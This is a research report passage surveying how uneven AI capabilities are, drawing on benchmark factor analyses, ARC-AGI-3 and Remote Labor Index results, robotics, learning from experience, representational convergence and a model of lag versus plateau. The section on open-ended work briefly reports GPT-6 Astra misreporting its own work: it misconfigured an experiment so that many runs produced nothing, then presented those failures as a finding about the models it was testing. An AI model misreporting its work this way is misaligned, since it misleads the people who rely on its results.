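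Other factor analyses disagree about the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found separate factors for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling with another from the same year that found a single general factor. Some disagreement is likely when the scores are unreliable. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and found substantial measurement noise in the overall scores.

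Models could show a perfect general factor without becoming more like people. If each new model scored five points higher than the last on every benchmark, one factor would explain all the variation in scores, but the pattern of strengths and weaknesses would stay the same.

### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI tests are designed to expose differences between people and models. The third version gives the player a series of simple turn-based games without explaining the rules or the goal, so the player has to work out both by exploring and then plan how to win. When the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the test, people could solve every game and the best models scored below 1%.

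The gap closed within nine months:

| Date | Model | Standard setup | Setup that retains reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Best models | Below 1% | |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the December figures from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, so it did not succeed just by trying everything. It worked out the rules of each game, wrote them as logical statements and invented its own shorthand to track the game.

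In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, with a summary when the record becomes too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of one game once it could keep its reasoning. No leading model had solved any level beyond the first in the standard setup. NVIDIA (2026) built a more elaborate agent system around Claude Opus 5 and raised its score from 30% to 100%.

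These improvements required no change to the models' weights. People remember what they have just tried in a game, so a setup that discards a model's reasoning gives the model a handicap that people do not have. Much of the original difference therefore came from the program around the model, and engineers could remove that part without further scaling.

The agent in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard using a compressed open model on a single graphics processor. It tested ideas about each game and recorded confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs in files. Frieder did not train the weights on the test games, although one submitted version used reinforcement learning on records of earlier play. This small system's success is evidence that this kind of exploration does not require the largest models.

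The claim that people solve every task may hold for a group but not for most individuals in it. On the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, panels of people solved every task, but *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the average individual scored 60%.

The history of these tests also makes the gap between humans and models look misleadingly permanent. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) states that every version is meant to be "easy for humans, hard for AI". When models master one version, the foundation designs another around something they still do badly. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether models can create new ideas. Each new version will probably begin with a large gap, so progress on a fixed version is more informative. On ARC-AGI-3, that progress was extremely fast.

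### Sight and physical skill

Visual perception has improved but remains a relative weakness. In Hendrycks and colleagues' profile, GPT-4 scored 0% for visual processing and GPT-5 scored 40%. By November 2026 the best models rarely failed the easy questions in Humanity's First Exam, but perception still caused most of the errors across the models tested. The errors have become rarer, but they are still ones a person would seldom make, such as miscounting steaming mugs.

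Physical skill is much harder to track over time because robots have different bodies and laboratories often report results only for their own machines. Simulated households allow a fairer comparison. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, robots had to complete 50 long household tasks in a realistic simulation, and the winning entry scored 26%, including partial credit. AI models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad that same year, which shows how uneven AI's abilities were. The robotics result is now a year old, so it is weak evidence of what robots can currently do.

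A larger language model would not automatically close this gap. Controlling a hand requires information about force, balance and timing that is mostly missing from text, and developers usually have to collect it from robots or simulators. If physical skill catches up, new data may be a bigger cause than scale.

### Learning from experience

People get better at a job by doing it, while a released model's weights stay fixed. Epoch AI built the benchmark EBR-bench to test whether models can improve in some other way, such as by keeping notes. In the benchmark, a model repeatedly plays the complex board game *Earthborne Rangers*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported little evidence in July that models learned from their earlier games.

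Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that within six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. This improvement came from one model replacing another, whereas a person who improved that much would have done so by playing the game.

ARC-AGI-3 falls between these cases, because a model learns the rules of one game while playing it. Frieder's files let an agent keep what it had learned even after its context was full. Notes like these work well for rules that someone can write down, but they may work less well for skills that people build through practice and cannot explain. Repeated tests like EBR-bench could show whether notes and longer contexts are enough, or whether models also need to change their weights after release.

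### Paid projects and open-ended work

The largest measured improvement on realistic work is on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects from 23 fields, such as architecture, video and data analysis. People judge whether each result is at least as good as a professional's. When Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded at 2.5% of the projects. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded at 41.3%, and that two slightly older models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, each succeeded at about 21%.

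The odds of success thus rose about 27-fold in 13 months. Because people judge the results, this is good evidence that progress extends beyond tasks a program can check. The rise also rules out a plateau below 41% for this kind of work. But companies may have trained models on similar projects, so the gain could come from direct training as easily as from transfer. Success rates also change fastest near 50%, and the remaining projects may be harder.

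Models do less well when they are judged on everything an employer expects. Hong and colleagues tested models on work from Epoch AI and found them better at clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than at open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models instead of recognising its own mistake. When asked for a graphic in Epoch AI's style, Claude Fable 5.1 included so much information that the graphic was hard to read.

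The gap remained in the next generation of models. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that neither model met the standard for Epoch AI's employees, although they had the highest scores on that index. But the test may understate progress, because Epoch AI had already removed a chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do.

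In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, calls the newest models "Jagged AGI". By AGI he means AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do on a computer. He thinks the remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors, which makes them harder to describe.

In one trial, Mollick asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next turned the material into a children's game with bells to ring. The model also gave confident interpretations of the poems' rhythm without using what Auden had written about them. It fixed each problem within minutes of Mollick pointing it out, but had not identified any of them itself.

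In another trial, the model screened 22 business ideas and produced a plan that would have impressed Mollick if it had come from a team of MBA students. He stopped the trial before the business could start selling, because he worried that it would take people's money without giving them anything of quality. He also did not know how well the model would handle sales and marketing. These are one person's impressions, and Mollick admits that it is sometimes hard to tell whether the model lacks taste or the request was unclear. But they match Hong and colleagues' finding that models struggle most when nobody has specified what a good result looks like.

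### Do internal representations converge?

Two systems could get the same test scores by very different means, so some researchers compare what happens inside them. A neural network's representation of a picture or sentence is the pattern of activity that the input produces in the network. In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of the world. Their main argument is that few representations suit a great many tasks at once, so broadly trained networks end up with similar ones.

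Huh and colleagues tested about 1,000 pictures with captions. For each picture, they listed the ten others that a vision network represented most similarly, and the ten whose captions a language model represented most similarly. The two lists overlapped more when the language model was more capable, reaching about 16% in the best case, compared with about 1% by chance. The paper left open whether the remaining difference was noise or a real disagreement.

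Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić argued in 2026 that the trend may come from the way researchers measure similarity, because larger networks receive higher scores even when they have nothing meaningful in common. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence in the overall arrangement of the representations disappeared. The networks still represented the same items as close neighbours, which supports a weaker form of the hypothesis.

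Convergence between AI models would not make them similar to animals. As earlier image-recognition networks became more accurate, they also became better at predicting neural activity in the monkey inferotemporal cortex, which helps to recognise objects. In 2023 Drew Linsley and colleagues reported that this relationship had reversed, and that the most accurate networks were becoming worse models of the monkey brain. They also found that the networks relied on different parts of an image than the monkey brain did. Training a network to use the features that people find important removed the trade-off between accuracy and similarity to the brain.

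This comparison is closer to a fair test of lasting differences than comparing language models with each other, because the monkeys and the networks shared neither training nor data. It supports the view that more optimisation can make two systems less alike. But the networks learned to label photographs, a much narrower task than anything a monkey's visual system does.

By another measure, though, vision networks have become more like people. When a picture combines the shape of a cat with the texture of elephant skin, people identify it by shape about 96% of the time. Most earlier vision networks did so 20% to 30% of the time. Google's ViT-22B, a network with 22 billion weights, reached 87% in 2023. A network can evidently become more like people in what it recognises while the organisation of its internal activity becomes less like a monkey's.

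Models' mistakes are growing more alike as well. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models and found that on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong options and models picked among them at random, they would agree 33% of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Shashwat Goel and colleagues reported a similar trend that year, using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone.

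Shared training text or faulty answer keys could explain this. The questions that strong models get wrong may also tend to have one especially plausible wrong answer. To find out whether the models' errors are becoming more humanlike, researchers would have to give people the same questions and compare their wrong answers with the models'.

### A test for lag or plateau

An untrained skill can trail a trained one by a fixed time, or it can level off and never catch up. A simple calculation shows how to tell the difference. Suppose that a developer doubles the effective training effort every year, and that a quarter of it also counts towards a skill the developer never trains. The untrained skill then always has the effort that the trained one had two years earlier, because a quarter is two halvings. More generally, if a fraction *q* of the effort transfers and effort grows by a factor *g*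 each year, the lag in years is

$$L=\frac{\ln(1/q)}{\ln g}$$

Now suppose instead that transfer starts at the same rate but saturates, so it can never contribute more than one unit of effort. The table gives the success rates if effort *e* produces a success rate of 1 − *e*<sup>−effort</sup>, where the *e* in the formula is the usual constant, about 2.72:

| Year | Effort | Trained skill | Untrained skill, steady transfer | Untrained skill, saturating transfer | Lag with saturating transfer |
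|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 39% | 12% | 11% | 2.1 years |
| 1 | 1 | 63% | 22% | 20% | 2.2 years |
| 2 | 2 | 86% | 39% | 33% | 2.3 years |
| 3 | 4 | 98% | 63% | 47% | 2.7 years |
| 4 | 8 | Over 99% | 86% | 58% | 3.2 years |
| 5 | 16 | Over 99% | 98% | 63% | 4.0 years |

If transfer saturates, the untrained skill never rises above about 63%. But the two possibilities look almost the same for about the first two years. A test of 100 tasks has a standard error of four or five points, so it could not clearly separate them until year 3, when they differ by 16 points.

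Researchers can calculate the lag by finding when the trained skill had the untrained skill's current score. If the lag stays at two years, the untrained skill is following the same path, but a growing lag is a sign that transfer may be running out. Todd's estimate that models are a couple of years behind on hard-to-check tasks is a single measurement of this kind, so it fits both columns. Repeating it every year would show whether the lag is growing.

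The lag can also grow while the transfer rate stays the same, if the developer's effort grows more slowly. If effort began to double only every two years, a steady transfer rate of a quarter would produce a lag of four years, which is still two doublings. Researchers should therefore measure the lag in doublings of effort as well as in years.

Such a test would require the developer to confirm that training left out the skill and anything closely resembling it. Researchers would have to use the same secret tasks for at least three or four generations of models, and the tasks would have to be hard enough that the best models did not reach the top score. Researchers would also need to know how much training effort went into each model. The Remote Labor Index and ARC-AGI-3 provide scores over time, but outsiders do not know how much the models practised similar tasks or how much effort each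 company spent.

### Larger models, longer reinforcement learning and wider training

"Scaling" can refer to several changes that companies usually make together. A new model may have more weights, a longer period of reinforcement learning and many new kinds of training task. Any of these might make its profile more even, and each would mean something different for the comparison with natural selection.

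The effect of size is the hardest to isolate. Tang and colleagues applied the same kind of reinforcement learning to models with 104 billion and a trillion weights, and the larger one did much better at mathematics. But they had trained both models on mathematics, so the result does not show whether a larger model transfers more of its training to other skills.

Longer reinforcement learning on a fixed set of problems can make a model's abilities more uneven. In the training run that Yue and colleagues followed, later steps improved performance far more on the practised problems than on new ones. The model was small. The new problems came from the same collection as the practised ones, so the gap might have been larger for unrelated skills.

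Wider training most clearly helps with skills a model lacks. Wang and colleagues trained a small model that barely improved at agent tasks until its training included them. Extending the objective to cover more skills in this way makes a model's profile more even. Morris and colleagues suggest that more varied pretraining data may also smooth the profile, while reinforcement learning on specific goals may make it more jagged, but they have not tested either idea.

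A developer could separate the three causes by training eight models with every combination of two sizes, two lengths of reinforcement learning and two sets of training tasks, one wider than the other. All eight would learn from the same text and then be tested on skills that appeared in neither set of tasks. If the larger models performed more evenly across these skills regardless of the other changes, that would support the view that general ability develops whatever the reward. If only the wider set of tasks helped, the content of the objective would matter most, as Karpathy argues. Repeating the experiment with a different collection of text would test the third view, that data matters more than either.

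The eight models could be small enough for a university to afford, but the result might not hold for the largest models. Tang and colleagues saw a distinct phase of discovery in a model with a trillion weights, but reinforcement learning on much smaller models has often reduced the range of problems they can solve.
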